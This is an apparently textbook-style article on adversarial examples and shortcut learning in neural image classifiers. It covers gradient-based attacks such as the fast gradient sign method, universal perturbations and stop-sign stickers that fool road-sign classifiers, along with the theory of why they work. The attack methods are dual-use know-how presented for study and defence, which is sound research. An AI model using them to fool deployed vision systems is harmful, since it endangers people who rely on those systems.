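# Adversarial examples and shortcut learning in neural network vision

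## Image classifiers, test sets and three kinds of failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a handwritten digit, an animal or a kind of vehicle. The best classifiers of the past decade have been neural networks, and they make few mistakes on the usual tests. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) reported a network that correctly labelled 99.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and 88.55% in ImageNet, a much harder one. Yet such networks can mislabel a picture after a change too faint for a person to notice, and they can label a cow correctly mainly because of the grass under it. Researchers call pictures altered to cause mistakes adversarial examples, and they call reliance on cues like the grass shortcut learning.

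### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one brightness value for each greyscale pixel or three values (red, green and blue) for each colour pixel. At the common precision of 8 bits, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which named adversarial examples, treats a classifier as a function from such a list to one of k labels. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

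Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answer is for a labelled image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a picture of a cow, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight increased slightly. Pardo (2020) explains in the lecture slides *Adversarial Examples* that the gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The training program therefore takes a small step in the opposite direction: new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many batches of images. The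 backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers.

The same calculation works with the weights held fixed and the pixels treated as the adjustable quantities. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one number per pixel value. The sign of each number shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that finding this gradient takes little computation. Anyone who has the network's weights and wants it to fail can therefore work out which way to change every pixel at once.

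### Two architectures and three datasets

Most work on these failures concerns two network designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A unit in an early layer responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels, its receptive field. This field widens in later layers but stays centred on one spot, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes. A vision transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets every patch draw on information from every other patch. The network must learn the patches' relative positions from data. When trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting), the vision transformer scored a few percentage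 points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat them.

Three datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, but in papers on classification "ImageNet" nearly always means the contest subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowdworkers to check the labels. They tried to choose varied images, but people tend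 to photograph things in their usual places.

### What an ordinary test set measures

Classifiers are usually tested by splitting a collection of labelled images at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. Accuracy on these unaltered test images is called clean accuracy. A random split guards against memorisation, because the network was not trained on the test images. It also guarantees that the test images are statistically like the training images, with the same photographers, cameras and habits of composition. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A high score on it is good evidence of how the classifier will perform on further images from the same source, but weak evidence of how it will perform on images from elsewhere. Mądry and Kolter, in their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, call this a limitation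 of supervised learning itself, since the data a system receives in use do not come from the distribution it was trained on.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much worse a classifier performs at places it has not seen. The images came from camera traps, which are cameras fixed in the wild that fire when an animal passes, so the background at each site hardly changes. The classifier was trained on images from ten of 20 sites in the American Southwest, then tested on images from other days at those ten sites and from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, for the same 15 classes of animal in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new sites, so it probably does not explain the gap. A random split of the images would have missed the gap. The dataset is still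 in use. *WildIng* (2026) tests a model built to recognise wildlife across regions, and reports accuracy on the dataset's images from both familiar and new sites.

### Norms and perturbation budgets

Studying small changes to an image requires a way to measure their size. The perturbation, δ, is the list of changes to the pixel values. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three 8-bit values change by +3, −4 and 0, the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.

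The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can give very different sizes for the same change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 ≈ 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Shifting only one value, by 127 levels, makes both norms about 0.5. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that an attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget therefore allows the small change to every value but not the large change to one value, and the ℓ2 budget allows only the latter.

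These limits are conventions that depend on the images. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.25, about 64 levels, because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and people can still read the digit. Every limit is a rough substitute for a condition that is hard to put into a formula, that a person would still give the image the same label. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a change with a large norm but no visible difference, and the definition excludes attacks that paste a conspicuous sticker into the scene. Croce and colleagues therefore describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

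A perturbation δ succeeds if it stays within the budget ε and the network gives an incorrect class the highest score at x + δ. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. When ε is zero, this equals clean accuracy. For larger budgets, nobody can compute it exactly on networks of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks, which search for a successful δ, usually with full knowledge of the network. If the attacks succeed on 34 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 66%, since a better search might succeed on some of the rest. In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under the benchmark's standard attacks. A different set of attacks lowered the robust accuracy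 to 66.56%. The gap between clean and robust accuracy has not closed. Among the robust ImageNet models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compared, clean accuracy ranged from 50 to 84% and robust accuracy, with a budget of 4/255, from 26 to 64%.

### One cow, three failures

A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a pasture. An attacker who has the weights uses the gradient to change each pixel value by at most 4 levels, and the top label becomes "ostrich", as it did for the altered photographs that Szegedy and colleagues published. To a person, the photograph looks the same. This is a worst-case failure because the attacker has picked the most damaging change available. Random noise of the same size would very rarely cause the same error.

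A classifier can correctly label an unaltered photograph of a cow in a pasture because of the grass rather than the animal. The test counts this as a success, and more photographs of cows in pastures won't reveal the faulty rule. Revealing it requires images that separate the cow from the grass, such as a photograph of an empty pasture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) cites a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

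Finally, accuracy drops when the data in use differ from the training data, a change called distribution shift. Beery and colleagues submitted photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a picture taken in an alpine pasture. For one beach picture, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for another the closest label was "mammal". A few hand-picked photographs are weak evidence, but the camera-trap results show the same kind of failure over thousands of images.

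The grass rule is one possible explanation for the beach failure. Accuracy on beach cows could also fall because the light is harsher, the animal is further away or the camera is different. The camera-trap study provides a partial check. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, error fell from 41.04% to 19.56% at new sites and from 19.06% to 8.14% at familiar ones. The gap between new and familiar sites roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the two error rates rose. Scenery outside the box therefore cannot be the whole cause of the gap, and some of the improvement may have come from the animal filling more of the frame.

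Neither of these failures implies the adversarial one. A classifier that relies only on grass might well resist every change of 4 levels, because turning a pasture into sand takes far larger changes. A classifier that ignores backgrounds might still have adversarial examples. Whether the failures share a cause in actual networks is an empirical question. Geirhos and colleagues think they partly do. On their reading, adversarial perturbations alter patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see, and these patterns would be unusually subtle shortcuts.

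### Shortcuts as a class of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They make this precise with nested sets of rules and a toy experiment. They trained a small, fully connected (non-convolutional) network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing on images where position no longer indicated class.

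The outermost set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. The next set holds the rules that fit the training data, some of which only memorise the training images and fail on new ones. A smaller set holds the rules that also pass the ordinary i.i.d. test. In the toy problem, these include judging by shape, counting the white pixels (the moons are smaller) and judging by position. All three score well, so the test cannot show which one the network has learned. The innermost set holds the intended rule, here shape, which still works when the objects move or change size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but lies outside the innermost set. In the cow example, memorising the photographs would fit only the training data, detecting grass would be a shortcut, and recognising the animal's form would be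 the intended rule.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is partly subjective, because which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". People bring to the star and moon images the expectation that shape is the right rule and position the wrong one. For real photographs, they can rarely write the intended rule down, which is why they turned to machine learning. Showing that a model has learned a shortcut therefore requires test images from outside the training distribution and agreement about the correct answers to them. White noise images would be outside that distribution, but they have no correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test should be one that most current models do poorly on. Such a test is useful for finding faults, but because it is chosen for being one that models fail, it cannot show how often they fail in ordinary use.

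Collecting more images does not by itself remove a shortcut. If cows stand on grass in a thousand photographs, they will mostly stand on grass in a million, and recognizing the grass will still fit the data as well as recognizing the cow. When two rules fit equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias is the sum of the assumptions built into the network's architecture, training data and loss function. A convolutional network, for example, would not have learned the position shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use.

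Some later work creates the shortcut on purpose, so nobody has to guess which rule the network was intended to learn. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a small MNIST digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 training image, so that the digit nearly always matched the class. They also trained a second copy of the network on images whose digits had no link with the class. They measured shortcut learning by how many more errors the first network made than the second on test images without the link. The digit is an artificial cue, however, and would not appear in ordinary photographs.

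### Which study answers which question

An attack searches for a harmful perturbation within a set budget. A successful attack proves that one exists for that image and network, but a failed search does not rule one out, so tests of defences depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Researchers alter training sets or examine a network's internal representations to find out what the perturbations exploit. Mathematical models can show that certain assumptions about data and classifiers imply vulnerability, but these results apply to photographs only as far as the assumptions hold for them.

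The basic tool for studying shortcuts is an image that separates cues that normally occur together. If its shape and texture belong to different classes, the network's answer shows which cue it favors, but measuring how well it could classify with either cue alone requires removing the other. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data to test whether the network learns it. Auditing medical and other working systems is harder because researchers must find cues that nobody planted. Comparisons with human observers test whether people make the same errors as networks on the same images. Running many models on new test sets measures how far accuracy falls under a distribution shift and whether some models lose less than their clean accuracy would predict, but it seldom identifies the cause.

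## Searching for small perturbations that change the answer

People were deceiving automatic classifiers long before neural networks could recognise photographs well. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer who knows or guesses the weights can add harmless words with negative weights until the total falls below the limit. Dalvi and colleagues studied this kind of contest in *Adversarial classification* (2004), as did Biggio and colleagues in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) cites Dalvi's work for the general weakness and Biggio's for attacks that change the input only slightly. A person can still spot a spam message padded with stray words, but in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found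 that changes that fool an image classifier can be too small to see.

### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value within the range of a real image. The condition on the label is awkward, because a label jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

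minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability. A larger constant c penalises distortion more heavily, which keeps the perturbation smaller but may leave the label unchanged. They solved this problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses gradients, and searched over c for a small perturbation that still produced the label l. The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so the routine finds a small perturbation but cannot guarantee the smallest.

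The search worked on every image tested, for every network. Distortion was measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels. The published examples were selected at random. On MNIST, two small fully connected networks with test errors of about 1.6% needed more distortion to get every training digit wrong, averaging 0.058 and 0.065.

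The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of the adversarial perturbations, to a sample of digits. Accuracy was still 51%, even though people could hardly read the results. It was 0% on the adversarial digits, which people read easily.

### The same images defeat other networks

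Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered to fool one network can also fool another, which suggests that these weak spots are not just accidents of one training run. Perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with two layers of 100 units, which made no errors on the unaltered digits. Perturbations made for the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. Gaussian noise of a larger size, 0.1, caused no errors in either network.

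Perturbations made for a heavily regularised linear classifier transferred best, causing error rates of 47 to 48% in the two networks. These perturbations were the largest, with an average distortion of 0.14, more than twice that of the perturbations made for the two networks. Their size can't fully explain the errors, since Gaussian noise of 0.3 caused error rates of only 4 to 5%.

Networks trained on the same digits might share weaknesses because they share the data. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then attacked each in turn on the test digits. They also tried enlarging the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1. The table gives the errors of the other two networks under each attack.

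| Change to the test digits | Errors, trained on the same half as the attacked network | Errors, trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, about 0.06 | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| Adversarial, about 0.06 | 6% and 26% | 5–8% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | about 3% | about 3% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% and 98% | 22–50% |

Adversarial examples still transfer between networks trained on entirely different images, though much less often, so accidents of one training run can't be the full explanation. With the enlarged perturbations, a network trained on the same half of the data misclassified nearly every digit, while one trained on the other half misclassified at most half of them. These are small networks on an easy dataset, so the percentages are weak evidence about photographs. Later researchers proposed that separately trained networks learn the same predictive but fragile features,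 but that explanation needs its own experiments.

To explain why adversarial examples exist, Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that these images are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, just as there are rational numbers near every real number. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could stretch a difference between two inputs. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would have guaranteed that tiny perturbations stay harmless, but the researchers noted that a large one doesn't prove that any are harmful, because no actual perturbation has to be stretched by the maximum amount at every layer.

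*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the stretching argument "not very persuasive" because the bound describes the whole input space rather than the regions around real images. David Choi, a member of the group, wondered whether the effect was a general feature of very high-dimensional spaces, where most points may lie close to some boundary between classes.

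### The linear explanation

A month after that meeting, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that high dimension was indeed enough, even for the simplest classifier. A linear model computes a score w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. Adding a perturbation η gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose no element of η can exceed ε in size. The extra term w·η is then greatest when every element has size ε and the same sign as its weight, so η = ε sign(w). Every term in the sum then raises the score, and with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total increase is εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

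A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value changes by one brightness level (ε = 1/255), with signs chosen so that every change moves the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. For n weights of equal size m, the typical shift is then εm√n, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. In a two-class model whose score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 5.9 the wrong way lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.21, while the typical random shift leaves it at 0.99.

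The weight size of 0.01 is an assumption. If models with more inputs had proportionally smaller weights, εmn would not grow. The arithmetic therefore shows that a linear model can be fragile in high dimensions, but not that every such model must be.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough. Designers favour near-linear units, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero for the rest, because networks built from them are easier to train. Near an image x, one can approximate the loss J by a flat surface:

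J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Raising the loss as far as possible within the budget is now the problem already solved for the linear model, with g in place of w. The answer is η = ε sign(g), so the attacked image is x + ε sign(g). Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one pass of backpropagation, where L-BFGS needs many.

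On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method caused an error rate of 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images that the researchers had rescaled before perturbing them.

Because the attack took so little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it at every step of training. They recomputed the attacked images against the current weights each time, and trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on those images. This adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the two versions they tried left error rates under attack of 86.2% and 90.4%. That fits the arithmetic above, since noise barely changes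 the score and so gives the network little to learn from.

The 17.9% error rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could cause, because the researchers measured it with the same one-step attack they had trained against. Attacks that take many smaller steps later broke many defences of this kind. The trained network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was also 81.4%, so its confidence gave little sign of its errors.

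### Testing the explanation

If near-linearity is the cause, linear models should fail at least as badly as deep ones, and they do. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 99.9% under the MNIST attack. The error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a two-class model like this one, the method is exact. These results are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples require depth or extreme nonlinearity.

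Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a highly nonlinear model that gives a high score only to inputs close to a learned centre. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, the RBF network is a poor classifier in general, and the researchers could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the data well. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not help much either, and the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against all twelve.

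The linear view could also explain transfer. If networks trained on one task resemble the same underlying linear classifier, a perturbation that fools one should fool the others, often into the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on adversarial digits made for a maxout network. When both models erred, a softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network chose it 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer but not all of it. They also moved outwards from an image along the attack direction and found wrong answers over a long unbroken stretch, which is hard to reconcile with the densely scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

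Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to check directly whether a deep network is close to linear between an image and its adversarial counterpart. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so any straight line through its input space breaks into segments on which the network is exactly linear. Their algorithm computes every breakpoint. They drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to misclassified versions altered with the fast gradient sign method. If the linear explanation held in its strictest form, each line would be a single segment.

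The lines crossed many segments. To see whether the slope changed much between segments, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along each line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. The flat surface that the attack relies on is therefore a poor description of the network, even over these short distances. Lines in the attack direction also tended to have more breakpoints than lines in random directions, but the effect was modest. On one of the datasets, the median ratio for ordinary networks was 1.36, and a quarter of the lines had a ratio below 1.

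Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear segments for the same change in the input, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. If excessive linearity caused the weakness, one would expect the opposite. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether the smoother behaviour produces the resistance or results from it.

Experiments by Kurakin and colleagues support the same conclusion. They attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with the one-step method and with a version that takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each. In a two-class linear model, the gradient's signs never change, so recomputing them would gain nothing. On Inception, with a budget of 4 levels, accuracy was 33.3% after the single step and 12.7% after the repeated steps. Each figure comes from a separate sample of about a hundred images, so the size of the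 gap is uncertain.

Part of the linear explanation is still useful. Many small, coordinated changes to the input can add up to a large change in a linear model's output, which is enough to make the model fail. For deep networks, the gradient at the image clearly gives a good direction to start in. This does not show that deep networks fail because they are too linear, and the measurements along the lines are evidence against that claim in its original form.

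### Confident labels for meaningless images

Szegedy and colleagues had started each search from a real photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, instead looked for any image that a network would label with confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm changed images at random and kept, for each class, the one to which the network gave the highest probability. In one version, it changed pixels independently, and the results looked like television static. In the other, it evolved small programs that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

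On a network trained on MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though the images look nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the patterns contain a feature typical of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has orange against blue water, though few people would name either object without a hint. A classifier only has to learn what separates its classes, and orange on blue may be enough to separate starfish from the other 999 classes. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements by hand, the network's confidence dropped slightly for many images. They took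 this as a sign that the network responds more to parts of an object than to its overall structure.

These images also transfer between networks. Two networks with AlexNet's design that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of them, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a different design, agreed on roughly a fifth. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining on the images under an extra "fooling" label left the networks as easy to fool as before. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network had partly learned to recognise the style of picture. It gave the "fooling" label to 45 of 70 patterned images that people had bred to look like real objects.

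Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such an elaborate search was unnecessary, at least on small datasets. They fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to an MNIST network. It gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, while the RBF network never did. Unlike an adversarial example, a meaningless image has no correct label, so the error lies in the network's confidence. The result shows that an ordinary network's probabilities mean little for inputs far from its training data.

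### One perturbation for many images

The early attacks computed a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v that would work on most images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the network gives x + v the same label as the original image x, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that moves x + v into another class, and adds that change to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough images.

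With 10,000 ImageNet training images and a budget of 10 levels per pixel value, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78 to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks they targeted. These are not error rates, because some of the original labels were already wrong. On one network with an ℓ2 budget, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while a random one of the same length changed 10%. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of the labels of new images.

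A perturbation computed for one network also changed between 39 and 74% of the labels the other networks assigned. An attacker could therefore often succeed without seeing the target network or computing anything for the particular image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced this to the shape of the boundaries between classes. For each image, they took the direction of the shortest route to a boundary. Most of these directions lay near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space, whereas unrelated directions would have spread evenly over the whole space. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 leading directions of that subspace changed nearly 38% of labels on images not used to find it, against 10% for a random perturbation from the full space. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that images share harmful directions, a part of their account that does not require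 strict linearity. It does not explain why training produces boundaries that line up in this way.

Retraining on images with universal perturbations helped only a little. For one network, the perturbation changed the labels of 93.7% of images before retraining, and a new perturbation computed against the retrained network changed 76.2%. After a second round of retraining, the share rose to 80.0%.

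### Printed photographs, road signs and solid objects

All these attacks feed the altered pixel values directly into the network. A camera adds blur, noise and colour changes, which might erase such small perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive.

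With the one-step method and a budget of 16 levels, accuracy was 79.8% on photographs of the clean images and 36.4% on photographs of the adversarial ones. Accuracy on the adversarial images had been 36.3% before printing, so printing and photographing them barely weakened the attack. The researchers also tested a stronger method, which takes many small steps towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This attack lost more of its effect, with accuracy rising from 1.0% before printing to 60.0% afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the finer pattern that repeated steps produce, which depends on exact pixel values that a photograph does not preserve.

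A road sign is a harder target than a sheet of paper, because a car sees it from changing distances and angles, and an attacker cannot alter the scenery behind it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these conditions into the search. They collected photographs of a stop sign from many positions and added artificial changes of brightness and cropping. They then looked for one perturbation δ that minimises

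λ‖M·δ‖ + (a penalty for unprintable colours) + (the average loss for the target label over all the views)

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and for each view the program moves and turns the perturbation along with the sign. Averaging over views favors patterns that work from many positions. The researchers shaped the mask to look like graffiti, so the stickers are easy to see but not suspicious. The stickers are not small, norm-bounded changes like those in the earlier attacks, but a person still reads the sign as "stop".

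In the laboratory test, black and white stickers made the classifier label the sign "speed limit 45" from all 15 camera positions. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A sticker shaped to resemble lettering succeeded from only two thirds of the laboratory positions.

Those numbers come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had trained the classifier themselves, knew all its weights and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With looser, partly random cropping, the share of pictures given the target label fell to 70% on average, though 90% were mislabelled. They also attacked a standard Inception v3 network, which labelled a microwave with one sticker on it as a phone in 90% of the test positions.

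Researchers disputed how much such results meant for real vehicles. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposes putting the pattern on the camera lens instead of the object, recounts the exchange. Lu and colleagues claimed in 2017 that attacks would not easily survive realistic changes of view. Athalye and colleagues and the road-sign team then each produced attacks that did. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Athalye's group 3D-printed small replicas of objects with altered surfaces, using only simulated changes of view in the search. Lu and colleagues answered in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene as well as name it, which is closer to what a car needs than labelling a cropped picture. Eykholt and colleagues responded that an improved version of their method could defeat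 the YOLO detector.

Later work complicates Kurakin and colleagues' finding that perturbations survive printing without special care. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary digital attacks with budgets of 2 to 16 levels, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack accounted for printing and photographing, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The two studies used different equipment, so they need not contradict each other. Both suggest that a failed physical attack may only need a better model of the camera.

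### Cause and frequency

An attack can work even when the theory behind it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method by assuming that a network is nearly linear around an image, but the method also succeeds on networks for which Sotoudeh and Thakur found that assumption false. High success rates are therefore weak evidence about why networks misclassify the perturbed images. They are compatible with fragile decision boundaries, shared linear structure, and reliance on faint but real patterns in the data.

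Success rates are also a poor guide to how often a network will fail in use. The 84.8% success rate on the road covers only frames showing a sign with stickers the researchers had computed for that classifier. It does not measure how many signs will ever have such stickers. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often adversarial inputs occur on their own. Their experiments suggest that Gaussian noise rarely produces one. Rain, glare and unusual viewing angles change images in other ways, so measuring the harm they do requires tests on naturally varying images.

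## Altered training sets and internal representations: what the perturbations exploit

A perturbation that makes a network label a dog as a cat might exploit a flaw in that one network. Or it might add a faint pattern that is more common in photographs of cats, in which case the network has learned something true about the data that people can't see. Better training might remove a flaw, but training for accuracy rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label. Attacks on trained networks can't distinguish the two cases, so Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, changed the training images and tested what new networks learned from them.

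### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It may measure something people can name, such as furriness, or something no person would recognise. Below, E is the average over images and their labels, and δ is a perturbation the attacker is allowed to make.

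- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is above zero. Its sign then tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ is above zero. It still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has done the most damage possible to each image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can reverse its link with the label.

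Two equally useful features can differ in robustness. Suppose an image consists of only two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. Both separate the classes equally well, with a usefulness of 0.71 after scaling. An attacker who can move the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 can lower the usefulness of the first number to 0.57 and that of the second to −0.71, so the second now indicates the wrong class as strongly as it previously indicated the right one.

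Ordinary training does not favour the first number over the second. In this example, the best linear classifier gives the second number ten times the weight of the first, because the second number's values are smaller. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions of the same shape, the classifier that fits the data best is most sensitive in the directions in which the data vary least. The attacker's budget, however, is the same in every direction. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss from a simplified attack is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features because they hurt classification of attacked images.

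### A training set built from a robust network

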